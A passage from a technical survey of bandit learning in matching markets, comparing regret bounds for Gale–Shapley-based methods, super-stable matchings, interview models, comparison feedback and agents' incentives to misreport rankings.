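The K log T/Δ term is the ordinary regret from an agent's own exploration. An agent whose match is better than each of the other arms by Δ must try each of those arms about log T/(2Δ²) times, and it loses Δ each time. Deriving this term requires a different market from the one in the table, because agent N's own gaps there are large.

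Better communication would not help, because the proof lets the agents coordinate in any way. The bound therefore also applies to a platform that sees every reward. Sankararaman and colleagues contrast their result with multi-player bandits, where regret of order log T/Δ is possible, and attribute the difference to conflicts that only the lower-ranked agent notices. Judging by their proof, the benchmark seems to matter more. If the goal were the largest total reward, nobody would need to learn which of its nearly tied arms agent 1 prefers, because giving it arm N could raise its reward only slightly and would lower agent N's reward by at least 1/4. Stability gives agent 1 priority however weak its preference is, so that preference has to be learned.

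Sankararaman and colleagues could not close the gap between their lower bound and their upper bound for UCB-D3. The lower bound assumes that agent N foresees each time another agent will pull its arm and moves to its second-best arm. An agent that doesn't move in time gets nothing in that round, and one that does may find its second-best arm taken too.

### Dropping bad arms early

Explore-then-Gale–Shapley tries an obviously unsuitable arm as many times as one that is almost the best. Under successive elimination, an agent drops an arm with gap g after about (log T)/g² trials, so that arm adds only about (log T)/g to the agent's regret.

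*Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (Wang and Li, 2024) applies this idea in rank order. Agent 1 runs elimination on all arms. Agent 2 runs it on all arms except the one agent 1 is currently using, agent 3 avoids the current arms of agents 1 and 2, and so on. In UCB-D3, agents avoid only the arms signalled at the end of the last phase, so they still collide with higher-ranked agents that are exploring.

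Without a platform, each agent keeps its choice for about log T rounds and then signals any change through planned conflicts, which encode the new arm's number in binary. With 100 arms, sending a number takes seven rounds. The regret from signalling does not grow with T, because agents stop signalling once their choices settle.

The regret of the agent in position i is of order

(i − 1) log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ

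The proof has to account for chains of displacement. If agent 1 tries agent 2's stable match, agent 2 may move to agent 3's, leaving agent 3 with a worse match. But only one agent can occupy agent 3's match in any round, so each exploratory trial that starts a chain displaces agent 3 for at most one round. The proof therefore only needs to count the trials made by higher-ranked agents.

The larger regret term disappears in markets where each agent i's stable match is its i-th favourite arm, as happens when all agents rank the arms alike. An arm at least as good as agent i's match is always available to it, as with the UCB platform under common preferences. Wang and Li prove that regret in these markets grows only as K log T/Δ.

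They also point out that Liu and colleagues' UCB platform makes the same choices in a serial dictatorship as the UCB version of their own method. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better proof. *Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2024) extends the better bound for the UCB platform to all markets that satisfy the α-condition.

### Markets with any preferences

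Without a common priority order, no agent can simply choose first. Kong, Wang and Li's adaptive Gale–Shapley algorithm instead alternates between elimination and proposals. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes it as follows:

1. The agents rotate through the arms and drop those that are clearly not their best. Each keeps at least N arms in its rotation, so that the agents can avoid one another.
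2. Once every agent has identified its best arm, all of them propose.
3. An agent whose proposal succeeds keeps its arm. A rejected agent starts looking for its next-best arm.
4. The agents repeat these steps until there are no more rejections.

An employer that gets its first choice and keeps it never has to rank the other workers. Optimal regret is of order

N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ

According to the survey, the N² comes from how the proof counts conflicts. Each step of the proposals may add regret of order N log T/Δ², and the proof allows for N steps.

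Suppose for the moment that Δ means the same thing in every bound. With five agents, Δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

| | 5 arms | 100 arms | 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 28,000 | 28,000 | 276,000 |
| Successive selection, in serial dictatorships | 29,000 | 55,000 | 304,000 |
| Adaptive Gale–Shapley | 140,000 | 166,000 | 414,000 |
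| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley | 28,000 | 553,000 | 5,526,000 |

The regret of Explore-then-Gale–Shapley matches the order of the lower bound when the number of agents, N, and the number of arms, K, are similar. The regret of Adaptive Gale–Shapley matches it when K is at least about N²/Δ, which is 500 arms here. The cases between these two ranges are unsolved.

The 2025 survey describes the general case as open and suggests reducing the number of conflicts per step. In June 2026, *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Kunisetty and Ghosh, 2026) gave a bound of N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ for ordinary rewards. This bound has the same order as before, and the paper describes it as optimal when there are far more arms than agents, but it does not settle the general case.

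If arms come and go, the lower bound itself rises. Uba and Yamaguchi consider markets in which N − 1 arms are always present and only one of the other K − N + 1 arms is available in each round. Higher-ranked agents have to learn about each of these changing arms separately, and a lower-ranked agent can pay for all of that exploration. Its regret is then at least of order

N(K − N + 1) log T/Δ²

provided that the agents are present for similar numbers of rounds and K is at most of order log T. When K is at least 2N, this has the same order as Uba and Yamaguchi's upper bound on pessimal regret, NK log T/Δ².

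### What Δ means in each bound

The bounds are harder to compare than they look, because Δ covers different pairs of arms. It is always the smallest gap for any agent among the pairs listed in the last column:

| Method | Order of regret | Type of regret | Assumptions | Gaps that count towards Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | at least max(N log T/Δ², K log T/Δ) | one stable matching | some serial dictatorships | stable match and worse arms |
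| ETC platform | K log T/Δ² | optimal | platform knows T and Δ | optimal match and worse arms |
| UCB platform | NK log T/Δ² | pessimal | platform | any two arms |
| Arm proposals | NK log T/Δ² | pessimal | platform; ties allowed | any two arms with different means |
| Conflict-avoiding UCB | log² T/Δ² × a factor exponential in a power of N | pessimal | visible matches | any two arms |
| UCB-D3 | NK log T/Δ² | one stable matching | serial dictatorship | stable match and worse arms |
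| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley | K log T/Δ² | optimal | visible signals | any two of an agent's N + 1 best arms |
| Successive selection | N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ | one stable matching | serial dictatorship | any two arms |
| Adaptive Gale–Shapley | N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ | optimal | any preferences | any two arms from the best down to the one just below the optimal match |

The row for arm proposals refers to the method by Kong and colleagues for markets with ties.

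*Matching in Multi-arm Bandit with Collision* (Zhang, Wang and Fang, 2022) also bounds optimal regret for any preferences, but accounts of the bound differ. Wang and Li give its order as NK log T/Δ² in their text but K log T/Δ² in their table, and the survey they later wrote with Kong also gives K log T/Δ². According to the survey, agents in the 2022 paper's algorithm communicate through conflicts and don't need to see each other's matches, so the algorithm avoids the public signals that explore-then-Gale–Shapley requires.

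The definition of Δ can change which method has the smaller bound. Suppose five employers choose among 100 workers, and all mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 100 means in that range, the smallest gap between any two workers is at most about 0.01, but each employer's stable match may still be 0.2 better than the next worker down. Over a million rounds, again without constants, the bound is about 173,000 for UCB-D3, where Δ is 0.2, and about 829,000 for successive selection, where Δ is 0.01. Successive selection has the supposedly better bound, but its number is larger here because its Δ includes pairs of workers that nobody needs to compare.

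Even Wang and Li's bound matches the lower bound only in form. In the market used to prove the lower bound, many arms have the same mean, 1/2 − Δ, for agent 1. The smallest gap between two arms is therefore 0, which makes Wang and Li's bound infinite.

Their proof depends on the stricter definition, under which the arms below an agent's match are worse than the match by at least Δ, 2Δ, 3Δ and so on. As in the bound for the UCB platform, these gaps limit the agent's total trials of those arms to about 2 log T/Δ², ignoring other constants. If all of these arms could be worse by exactly Δ, the same calculation would give N² log T/Δ² instead of N log T/Δ².

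The stricter definition also makes the K log T/Δ term too large. An agent's own exploration then adds at most about

log T/Δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

With 100 arms, the sum in brackets is about 5, not 100, so no single definition makes both terms of the two bounds agree. The survey also describes the difference in definitions as part of the open problem.

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* replaces the smallest gap with an "admissible gap", which depends on how much of the ranking the agents need in order to find a stable matching. The admissible gap is never smaller than the smallest gap overall, and in some markets it is much larger.

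When the features of jobs change from round to round, even a fixed gap is hard to define. Lin and colleagues allow occasional near-ties. They define the gap as the largest Δ for which, with probability at least 1 − log T/(TΔ²), all arms differ by at least Δ for every agent. This allows near-ties in about log T/Δ² of the T rounds, which matches the number of rounds needed to learn to precision Δ. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.05, near-ties may occur in about 0.55% of rounds.

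Kunisetty and Ghosh define the gap Δ by how agents value the arms instead of by the arms' mean rewards. Their agents overweight small probabilities, as people often do, so a rare large reward can make an arm more attractive than its mean suggests. If agents give a probability p the weight √p, a small error in estimating a rare event's probability becomes a much larger error in the arm's value. The bound for their version of explore-then-Gale–Shapley then contains 1/Δ⁴ instead of 1/Δ², which at Δ = 0.05 is 160,000 instead of 400.

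### Two interviews per round

All these bounds are for agents who learn about an arm only by holding it. Mirfakhar and colleagues separate learning from holding by letting applicants interview with firms before they apply. What an applicant learns in an interview does not count as a reward. Several applicants can interview with the same firm at once, so the researchers compare an interview to an open house or a careers fair.

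With a platform, one round works as follows:

1. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm on the current estimates of applicants and firms. This gives each applicant a firm to apply to.
2. The applicant interviews with that firm and with one other. The other firm changes in rotation, so that every applicant interviews with every firm at least once in K rounds.
3. Both sides update their estimates, and the applicant applies to the firm chosen in the first step.

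Applicant 2 can keep working at firm 2 while applicant 1 learns about it. This would not be possible with only one interview per round, because applicants may apply only to firms that have interviewed them.

Regret no longer grows with T, because interviews keep improving the estimates without any exploratory jobs. After t rounds of the rotation, each applicant has interviewed at each firm about t/K times. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an applicant ranks two given firms wrongly is then at most about exp(−tΔ²/K). Summed over all rounds, this bound is about K/Δ². With five firms and Δ = 0.05, an applicant ranks two given firms wrongly in at most about 2,000 rounds on average, however long the market runs.

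Adding this up over all applicants and firms gives optimal regret of order NK²/Δ². Firms may be learning their preferences too, and Δ includes their gaps. Mirfakhar and colleagues prove a lower bound of order NK/Δ² and conjecture that their upper bound can't be improved.

Ignoring constants, the bound with interviews, NK²/Δ², is smaller than K log T/Δ² only when T is large. With five agents, five arms and Δ = 0.05, the bound with interviews is 50,000, while K log T/Δ² is about 28,000 after a million rounds. The bound with interviews becomes smaller only after about 7 × 10¹⁰ rounds.

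Without a platform, applicants need public information about vacancies. In one version, an applicant can signal a problem by not applying, which leaves a visible vacancy, and the applicants agree to run the proposals again whenever this happens. Pessimal regret is then of order N⁴K²/Δ² for any preferences. Another version needs no such agreement, but outside α-reducible markets it requires three interviews per round, and its regret bound contains a constant that is at least about 10²⁰⁹ even with only three applicants and three firms.

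These results are consistent with Sankararaman and colleagues' lower bound. An applicant still needs on the order of log T/Δ² observations to rule out a near-best firm. In the earlier example, with Δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, that was about 2,760 observations, and rotating among five firms provides about 200,000 per firm. The lower bound on regret doesn't apply here because its last step requires that observing a firm takes it away from another applicant, and an interview doesn't do that.

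The model also assumes that interviews don't reduce an applicant's utility. If each one reduced it by a fixed amount c, two per round would add 2cT to an applicant's losses over T rounds, so losses would grow linearly with T rather than logarithmically. Applicants would do better to stop interviewing once they were sure enough of their rankings. They would still need about log(T)/Δ² interviews to rule out a near-best firm, so their losses would again grow with log T, but they would lose only c per observation instead of taking another applicant's job for a round.

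## Finding a stable matching from an incomplete ranking

Agents can often reach a stable matching long before they know their full rankings. In Roth's three-agent market from the background, the full rankings require nine comparisons, three per agent. A platform that knows the arms' priority orders needs only one of them, that agent 1 prefers arm 1 to arm 3. If the arms propose, arms 1 and 3 both start with agent 1, and arm 2 starts with agent 3. Agent 1 keeps arm 1, arm 3 moves on to agent 2, and everyone has a partner.

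The other eight comparisons can't make this matching unstable, because arms 1 and 2 have their first choices. Arm 3 prefers agent 1 to its own match, but agent 1 prefers the arm it holds.

Explore-then-Gale–Shapley, by contrast, keeps exploring until every agent has ranked its N best arms. Several papers from 2024 to 2026 look for an earlier point at which the agents know enough to stop.

### Partial rankings from confidence intervals

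Suppose an agent has the following confidence intervals for three arms:

| | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Arm 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Arm 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The interval for arm 1 lies entirely above the one for arm 3, so the agent ranks arm 1 above arm 3. Arm 2's interval overlaps both, so the agent cannot rank it against either arm. Three full rankings, called completions, agree with this partial ranking: 2, 1, 3; 1, 2, 3; and 1, 3, 2.

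A matching is super-stable if it is stable under every completion of everybody's partial rankings. As long as every interval contains its true mean, each agent's true ranking is one of these completions. A super-stable matching is therefore stable under the true preferences, even though nobody knows which completion is the true one. To check whether a matching is super-stable, the platform looks for an agent and an arm that might both prefer each other to their partners, given the partial rankings. If there is no such pair, the matching is super-stable.

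### Stable for certain, or best for certain

A super-stable matching need not be the best one for the agents. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two arms. Arm 1 prefers agent 1 and arm 2 prefers agent 2. The agents have not tried either arm, so their rankings can be completed in four ways. In the table, "straight" means each agent has the arm with its own number, and "crossed" means each has the arm with the other's number.

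| Agent 1's favourite | Agent 2's favourite | Stable matchings | Best for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 | arm 1 | straight | straight |
| arm 1 | arm 2 | straight | straight |
| arm 2 | arm 1 | straight and crossed | crossed |
| arm 2 | arm 2 | straight | straight |

The straight matching is stable in all four rows, so it is super-stable before anyone has tried an arm. But if the third row is true, both agents would gain by swapping. A platform that stopped at the straight matching would never detect this, and the agents' optimal regret would grow in proportion to T.

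A stable matching is pervasive if it is agent-optimal under every completion. Rastegari and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 for markets without learning. If agent 1 learns that it prefers arm 1, only the first two rows remain and the straight matching becomes pervasive, so agent 2 doesn't have to learn anything. If agent 1 learns that it prefers arm 2, the last two rows remain, and agent 2 must compare the arms as well.

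Every pervasive stable matching is super-stable, but finding a pervasive one usually takes more comparisons. In Roth's market, one comparison is enough to find a super-stable matching. Three are enough to make the same matching pervasive: agents 1 and 2 each have to know that they prefer arm 1 to arm 3, and agent 3 has to know that it prefers arm 2 to arm 3.

### The admissible gap

The admissible gap, which *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, by Soumya Basu, uses in place of the smallest gap, measures how hard it is to learn just enough. It takes three steps to define:

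1. Take all the partial rankings of the whole market that agree with the true preferences and have a super-stable matching.
2. For each of them, find the smallest gap among the comparisons it contains.
3. The largest of these numbers is the admissible gap.

The admissible gap is the gap for the hardest comparison in the easiest sufficient set of comparisons. The complete ranking is one of the candidates, so the admissible gap is never below the smallest gap. Athanasopoulos and colleagues use the same definition but require a pervasive stable matching in the first step. That leaves fewer candidates, so their gap is never larger than Basu's.

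In one of their examples, both agents prefer arm 1 and both arms prefer agent 1. Agent 1 and arm 1 have gaps of 0.5, while the gaps of agent 2 and arm 2 can be arbitrarily small, say 0.01. Once agent 1 and arm 1 know they are each other's first choice, agent 2 and arm 2 must match with each other, whatever they prefer. The admissible gap is therefore 0.5 in both versions.

The researchers prove that a platform finds the agent-optimal matching with probability at least 1 − δ if it tries every pair

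8 log(2NK/δ)/Δ²

times and then runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm on the averages. Here Δ can be either the smallest gap or their admissible gap. With δ = 10%, the smallest gap calls for about 350,600 trials of each pair and the admissible gap for 141.

The two versions of the admissible gap can be far apart. Basu gives a family of markets that includes this one:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
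| Agent 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Agent 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each arm gets a mean reward of 0.01 from the agent that ranks it second and 0.99 from each of the others. Matching each agent to the arm with the same number is super-stable once each agent has identified this arm as better than the one worth 0.01, and each arm has identified the agent it ranks last. These comparisons all have a gap of 0.98, so the admissible gap is 0.98.

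But if each of the three agents instead preferred the arm it actually ranks second, they could all have their preferred arms, and this stable matching would be better for them. To rule this out, at least one agent has to tell 0.99 from 0.98. If the platform requires a pervasive stable matching, the admissible gap in this market is only 0.01, and the decisive comparison takes about 9,600 times as many trials.

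### When neither side knows its preferences

Basu uses super-stable matchings in a market where the arms are learning too. Each match gives a noisy reward to the agent and another to the arm, as when a freelancer finds out what a client is like to work for. As described earlier, the platform collects partial rankings and continues its rotation until they are enough for a stable matching. The intervals are average ± √(6 log t/n), as in explore-then-Gale–Shapley. In every round, the platform runs Robert Irving's 1994 extension of the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which either finds a super-stable matching or establishes that there is none yet.

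In the extended algorithm, an agent proposes simultaneously to every arm on its list that it doesn't know to be worse than another arm on the list. An arm drops all agents that it knows to be worse than one of its proposers. If it still has several proposers it can't rank, it rejects them all, because accepting one might leave it in a blocking pair with another.

Suppose two agents are both known to prefer arm 1, but it is not yet known which agent arm 1 prefers. If arm 1 were matched with either agent, it might turn out to prefer the other, so it rejects both. Both agents then move on to arm 2, and at least one ends up unmatched. There is no super-stable matching yet, so the platform keeps exploring. If arm 1 were exactly indifferent between the two agents, the platform would have to explore forever.

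The expected number of rounds with an unstable matching is at most

K + NKπ²/3 + 96K log T/Δ²

where Δ is the admissible gap. The reasoning is short. After about 96 log T/Δ² trials of each pair, the intervals separate all options that differ by at least Δ. The partial rankings then contain every comparison in the easiest sufficient set, and perhaps some others. Extra comparisons can only remove completions, so a matching that was stable under all of them remains so.

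In the three-agent market above, this bound allows about 4,200 unstable rounds in a million. If the formula used the smallest gap, 0.01, instead, it would give about 40 million, which is more than the total number of rounds. As with conflict-avoiding UCB, a limit on unstable rounds also limits pessimal regret, here for the arms as well as the agents. Optimal regret has no such bound, because the platform stops at the first super-stable matching it finds.

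Without a platform, the agents can follow the same procedure in phases of at most N² rounds if they share two yes-or-no flags. One flag shows whether the last phase found a super-stable matching, and the other signals the start of a new phase. This adds at most N² + 1 rounds to the bound.

Basu also simulated a random market of eight agents and eight arms over 20 runs, with gaps between 0.2 and 0.5. The method had clearly lower pessimal regret than a centralized version of explore-then-Gale–Shapley that waits until both sides have ranked their N best options. The same was true in markets of five agents and five arms with various gaps and noise levels.

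### Markets where stability costs nothing to learn

A lower bound in the same paper shows which comparisons a platform can't avoid. The bound is on the number of unstable rounds, because a schedule of unstable matchings could make pessimal regret negative. In some markets, this number doesn't have to grow with T. For example, in the two-agent market from the background, the two stable matchings together include all four agent–arm pairs, so a platform that alternates between these matchings collects data on every pair without ever using an unstable one.

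When there are more arms than agents, the same arms are left unmatched in every stable matching, and these spare arms would accept any agent. Each agent therefore has to make sure that every spare arm is worse than its optimal match, and each trial of a spare arm makes the matching unstable. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, an agent's optimal match has a mean reward of 0.5, and three spare arms have means of 0.4. Over a large number of rounds T, the agent must try each spare arm about 50 log T times. For all three arms, that makes roughly 2,060 unstable rounds in a million.

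### Identifying the agents' best matching

Athanasopoulos and colleagues ask the platform to name the agent-optimal matching after as few rounds as possible, with a probability of error of at most δ. Losses along the way don't count. This kind of problem is called pure exploration, and it suits a platform that can run a trial period before it makes lasting assignments. Both sides are again uncertain, and the platform sees all rewards. Their method combines elimination with a test for a pervasive stable matching:

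1. Each agent and each arm keeps a list of possible partners whose place in its ranking is still open. It removes a partner once that partner's interval overlaps no other on the list.
2. The platform tries every pair in which at least one side still has the other on its list.
3. It updates the partial rankings and checks for a pervasive stable matching. An algorithm by Rastegari and colleagues does this in polynomial time.
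4. If there is one, the platform stops and returns it. Otherwise, it goes back to the second step.

The second step uses as few rounds as possible. By a theorem of Kőnig, this number equals the largest number of remaining pairs that involve any one agent or arm. With 20 agents and 20 arms, a full pass takes 20 rounds at first, and at most three once no agent or arm has more than three pairs left.

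The bound on the number of rounds is of order

largest sum, for any agent or arm, of log(8NK/(δg))/g² over its possible partners

where g is the admissible gap or the pair's own gap, whichever is larger. A pair's own gap is the smallest difference that separates either partner from the alternatives. The platform doesn't need to know any of these gaps. If it sets δ = 1/T and keeps the matching it has found, the same expression, with T in place of 1/δ, limits the expected number of rounds in which it uses anything other than the agent-optimal matching. The researchers describe this as the first such bound for two-sided uncertainty that doesn't depend on the smallest gap.

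The experiments used 100 random markets of each size, with neighbouring options between 0.2 and 1 apart. The allowed error probability was 10%, but every method compared found the right matching in every run, so the confidence intervals are wider than they need to be. Elimination and early stopping each saved many rounds, and with 20 agents and 20 arms, elimination alone saved more than early stopping alone. In another test of that size, only the agents were learning. Over 50 runs, the full method had lower regret than a central version of adaptive Gale–Shapley, in which a rejected agent has to start exploring again.

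Athanasopoulos and colleagues also tried using super-stable matchings as an intermediate step. Once the platform has found one, an agent can ignore every arm it knows to be worse than its partner in that matching, because its optimal match is at least as good as that partner. This removed many pairs but saved hardly any rounds, because a pass takes as long as the busiest agent or arm needs, and that agent or arm usually still had many pairs left.

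### Sampling only when two arms propose

If the arms know their priority orders, agents can put off comparing arms until they have to choose between them. Hosseini and colleagues let the arms propose. An agent with proposals from two arms repeatedly tries whichever has fewer trials until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, then keeps the better arm and rejects the other. In Roth's market, agent 1 compares arms 1 and 3, and no other agent tries any arm.

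The total number of trials, added up over all agents, is of order

E log(1/δ)/Δ²

up to logarithmic factors, where δ is again the permitted error probability and Δ the smallest gap. E is the researchers' count of the agent–arm pairs that matter for stability, from the section on ranking errors, applied to the agent-pessimal matching. Trying every pair equally takes order NK log(1/δ)/Δ² trials. In Roth's market E is 2 and NK is 9.

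The saving depends on how much the arms compete for the same agents. With 20 agents and 20 arms, E is zero if every arm ranks a different agent first, and can reach 381 out of 400 if they all rank the same agents highly. Hosseini and colleagues report that, in simulations of this size, the method found a stable matching considerably more reliably than uniform sampling did. But it always targets the agent-pessimal matching, and it can't be used when the arms are learning too.

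### How few samples can be enough

In *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025) work out the smallest number of samples any method needs when the error probability δ is very small. They assume the market has only one stable matching, and the platform tries one pair per round instead of a whole matching.

When the arms know their priority orders, the only arms that matter to an agent are its match and those that would accept it in place of what they have. The agent must have enough evidence that each of these rivals is worse than its match. For normal rewards with variance 1, the evidence from a trials of the match and b trials of the rival is

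(Δ²/2) × ab/(a + b)

and it has to reach about log(1/δ). With one rival, the cheapest way is to try both arms equally often, 4 log(1/δ)/Δ² times each. This is the formula from the section on ranking errors, which turns out to be the best possible here. In Roth's market only agent 1 has a rival to rule out. If its gap between arms 1 and 3 is 0.5 and δ is 0.1%, the platform needs about 221 samples in total.

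With several rivals, it is more efficient to sample the match more often than any one of them, because the match's average is used in every comparison. The researchers' algorithm computes the matching implied by the current averages and finds the rival with the least evidence against it. It then samples that rival or the match, whichever has been sampled too little relative to the ideal proportions. It stops when the evidence against every rival is strong enough. For one-sided learning, the researchers prove that the algorithm reaches the lower bound, including the constant, as δ approaches zero.

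If both sides are learning, the platform can rule out a blocking pair by showing that either the agent or the arm prefers its assigned match. When both do, the platform can combine the evidence from both sides. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each prefer the arm with their own number, and those arms prefer them too. The platform can rule out agent 1 with arm 2 using arm 2's preference, and agent 2 with arm 1 using agent 2's preference. Neither comparison involves agent 1's match with arm 1, so for some mean rewards, the platform following the ideal plan recommends that match without ever trying it.

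Pagare and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of three types of market, with five agents, five arms, normal rewards of variance 1, means between 2 and 7, and δ = 0.1%. They compared their algorithm with an older one that splits its samples between match and rival in a fixed proportion. The average number of samples was:

| Market | Agents learn: new | Agents learn: fixed split | Both learn: new | Both learn: fixed split |
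|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different favourites | 1,008 | 1,029 | 337 | 346 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1,459 | 1,519 | 1,214 | 1,299 |
| One common order of pairs | 1,918 | 2,016 | 1,433 | 1,472 |

The new algorithm takes only 2% to 7% fewer samples than the fixed split. Surprisingly, two-sided learning takes fewer samples than one-sided learning, where the arms' priority orders are already known. Knowing them can't make the same market harder, so the two halves of the table presumably come from markets with different preferences. The researchers support their two-sided algorithm with simulations and an idealized calculation without noise, but they have no proof that it is optimal.

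### Learning from comparisons instead of scores

All these methods assume that a match produces a number. Often there is only a comparison: one translation reads better than another, or a manager prefers one of two candidates. Liu, Wang and colleagues study markets where both sides learn from such comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each agent has a positive strength for each arm, and

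probability that arm a beats arm b = strength of a / (strength of a + strength of b)

With strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, arm a wins 60% of the comparisons. The closer the two strengths are, the closer each comparison is to a coin toss and the more comparisons the agent needs. Arms compare agents in the same way.

The baseline, P2ETG, repeats all comparisons until no two intervals overlap, then runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm. The main method, PrefLID, computes all the stable matchings for each remaining completion. If one matching is stable in all of them, it is super-stable and the search ends. Otherwise, PrefLID groups completions that share a stable matching into "islands" and picks an unresolved comparison that can tell the islands apart.

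Listing the completions is possible only late in the process. With five agents, five arms and no data, there are (5!)¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, completions. When each agent and arm has one undecided pair left, there are 1,024. PrefLID therefore begins by sampling for one agent or arm at a time until the number of completions falls below a set limit. Irving's algorithm can test for a super-stable matching without listing the completions, so the list is mainly useful for choosing the next comparison.

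One version of the procedure groups completions that are linked through a chain of shared stable matchings, and stops when only one group is left. This test is too weak because it can pass when no matching is stable in all completions. For example, in a market of two agents and two arms where no preferences are known, only the straight matching is stable in some completions, only the crossed one in others, and both in the rest. The completions where both are stable link the other two kinds, so there is only one group from the start. The short version of PrefLID in the main text has the correct test.

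Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the baseline's number of unstable rounds grows at most logarithmically with T. They also argue that PrefLID stops no later than the baseline if both collect the same samples, since complete rankings always settle the matching. This argument doesn't establish how much earlier PrefLID stops. Their theorem states that the smallest gap PrefLID has to resolve is no larger than the baseline's, but the proof implies that it is no smaller, because PrefLID needs only some of the baseline's comparisons.

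They tested both methods on simulated strengths and on data from LLMRouterBench, a collection of results for language models on various tasks. The models are one side of the market and the tasks are the other, and the aim is to match each task with a suitable model. PrefLID had lower cumulative regret than the baseline in every reported setting.

The language-model test is easy, however, because the researchers assume that a model and a task always give each other the same rank. For example, if a task is a model's third choice, the model is also that task's third choice. Each model's first-choice task therefore ranks that model first, so no two models compete for the same task. Real routing is likely to involve more conflict, because the same strong model may be the best choice for several tasks.

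## Whether an agent gains by misreporting or deviating

The regret bounds assume that every agent follows the prescribed method. Honesty is a reasonable assumption for a single run of the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Liu and colleagues recall that Roth and, separately, Dubins and Freedman proved in the early 1980s that no agent can get a better arm by submitting a false ranking if the agents propose and everyone else is truthful. An agent loses nothing by asking first for the arm it wants most, because a rejection doesn't hurt its chances with the next arm. A group of agents can't all gain by lying together, though one agent's false ranking can help others, as when agent 2 in Roth's three-agent market ranks arm 3 first.

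The one-shot result applies to the ETC platform, which fixes the exploration in advance and then collects one ranking from each agent. An agent on this platform does best when it ranks the arms by the average reward it has observed from each.

Participants may not act on such a result, because people often misreport even when it can't help them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) let language models choose on behalf of participants. Under the Gale–Shapley algorithm, the models reported truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under a variant of Gale–Shapley where it sometimes does. The models did not have to learn their preferences from rewards.

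### How a false report changes what others learn

When the platform collects a new ranking in every round, an agent's report also affects which arms the other agents try. Suppose two agents both prefer arm 1, while arm 1 prefers agent 1 and arm 2 prefers agent 2. Rewards are 0 or 1, with these means:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The only stable matching gives each agent the arm with its own number. If agent 2 always ranks arm 2 first, it always gets that arm, so agent 1 never tries arm 2 and keeps overrating it. Agent 2 can then rank arm 1 first and get it, while agent 1 goes to arm 2.

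But agent 1 now observes arm 2 in every such round, and its margin shrinks. By the usual UCB calculation, agent 2 can hold arm 1 at most about 520 times in a million rounds, for a total gain of about 370. Lying changes when agent 1 makes its mistakes but has little effect on how many it makes. An honest agent 2 would therefore gain about as much, since it ranks arm 1 first anyway and gets it whenever agent 1 tries arm 2.

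Liu and colleagues' logarithmic limit on such gains holds in every market because an agent can gain only when another agent misranks arms. Suppose agent i holds an arm better than its agent-optimal match. In the agent-optimal matching, this arm belongs to another agent, whom the arm prefers to agent i. If that agent now has a worse arm, it has misranked the two. If it has a better one, the same reasoning applies to the arm it now holds. Repeating this leads either to an agent with a worse arm or back to agent i. In the second case, an agent outside this cycle forms a blocking pair with one of the arms in it, as agent 2 does with arm 1 when agents 1 and 3 swap arms in Roth's market. In both cases, the mistaken agent holds the arm it overrates, so UCB limits how often this can happen.

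The guarantee is weaker than the one-shot result. An honest agent's regret can also grow with log T, so an agent that misreports skilfully might still do somewhat better. But when the market has only one stable matching, its advantage per round shrinks towards zero.

### Lying when there are several stable matchings

The theorem limits how much an agent can gain beyond its optimal match, but an agent that submits its UCB rankings honestly is guaranteed only its pessimal match. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an agent could do much better than its pessimal match by lying.

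The paper's three-agent market suggests that an agent could gain by misreporting. In that market, agent 3 keeps overrating arm 1, which leaves agents 1 and 2 with their second choices. Suppose agent 1 falsely ranks its last choice, arm 3, first. Agent 1 then proposes to arm 3, agent 2 to arm 2 and agent 3 to arm 1, so no agent is rejected. Agent 3 gets arm 1 and learns its value. Once agent 3 ranks arm 3 first again, agent 1 can return to its true ranking and get arm 1.

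With the gaps from the paper's simulation, agent 3 needs about 8,300 trials of arm 1 in a million rounds. In each of these rounds, agent 1 earns 1 less than it would from its second choice, but it earns 1 more in nearly all the others, so its total gain from lying is proportional to T. Agent 2 also gains, and agent 3 loses only 0.05 per trial.

To use this strategy, agent 1 would have to know or guess which error was holding it back, but agents don't see each other's estimates. An agent that tried the strategy in the wrong market would lose reward.

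### Deviating from conflict-avoiding UCB

Without a platform, an agent can deviate by not following the common algorithm when it chooses arms. Liu, Ruan and colleagues study what one agent can gain this way if all the others use conflict-avoiding UCB, in which agents avoid arms they would have lost in the last round.

If all arms share one priority order, the gain is again logarithmic. An agent can't influence those above it, because it never wins a conflict with them and they never avoid its arm. It gets an arm better than its stable match only if a higher-ranked agent has recently misjudged two arms. For the agent in position k, the expected number of such rounds is at most

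6k²(K − k) × (log T/Δ² + 1)

With five arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this is about 37,400 rounds for the third agent.

With different priority orders, an agent can exploit the rule for avoiding conflicts. Liu, Ruan and colleagues prove this with the following market:

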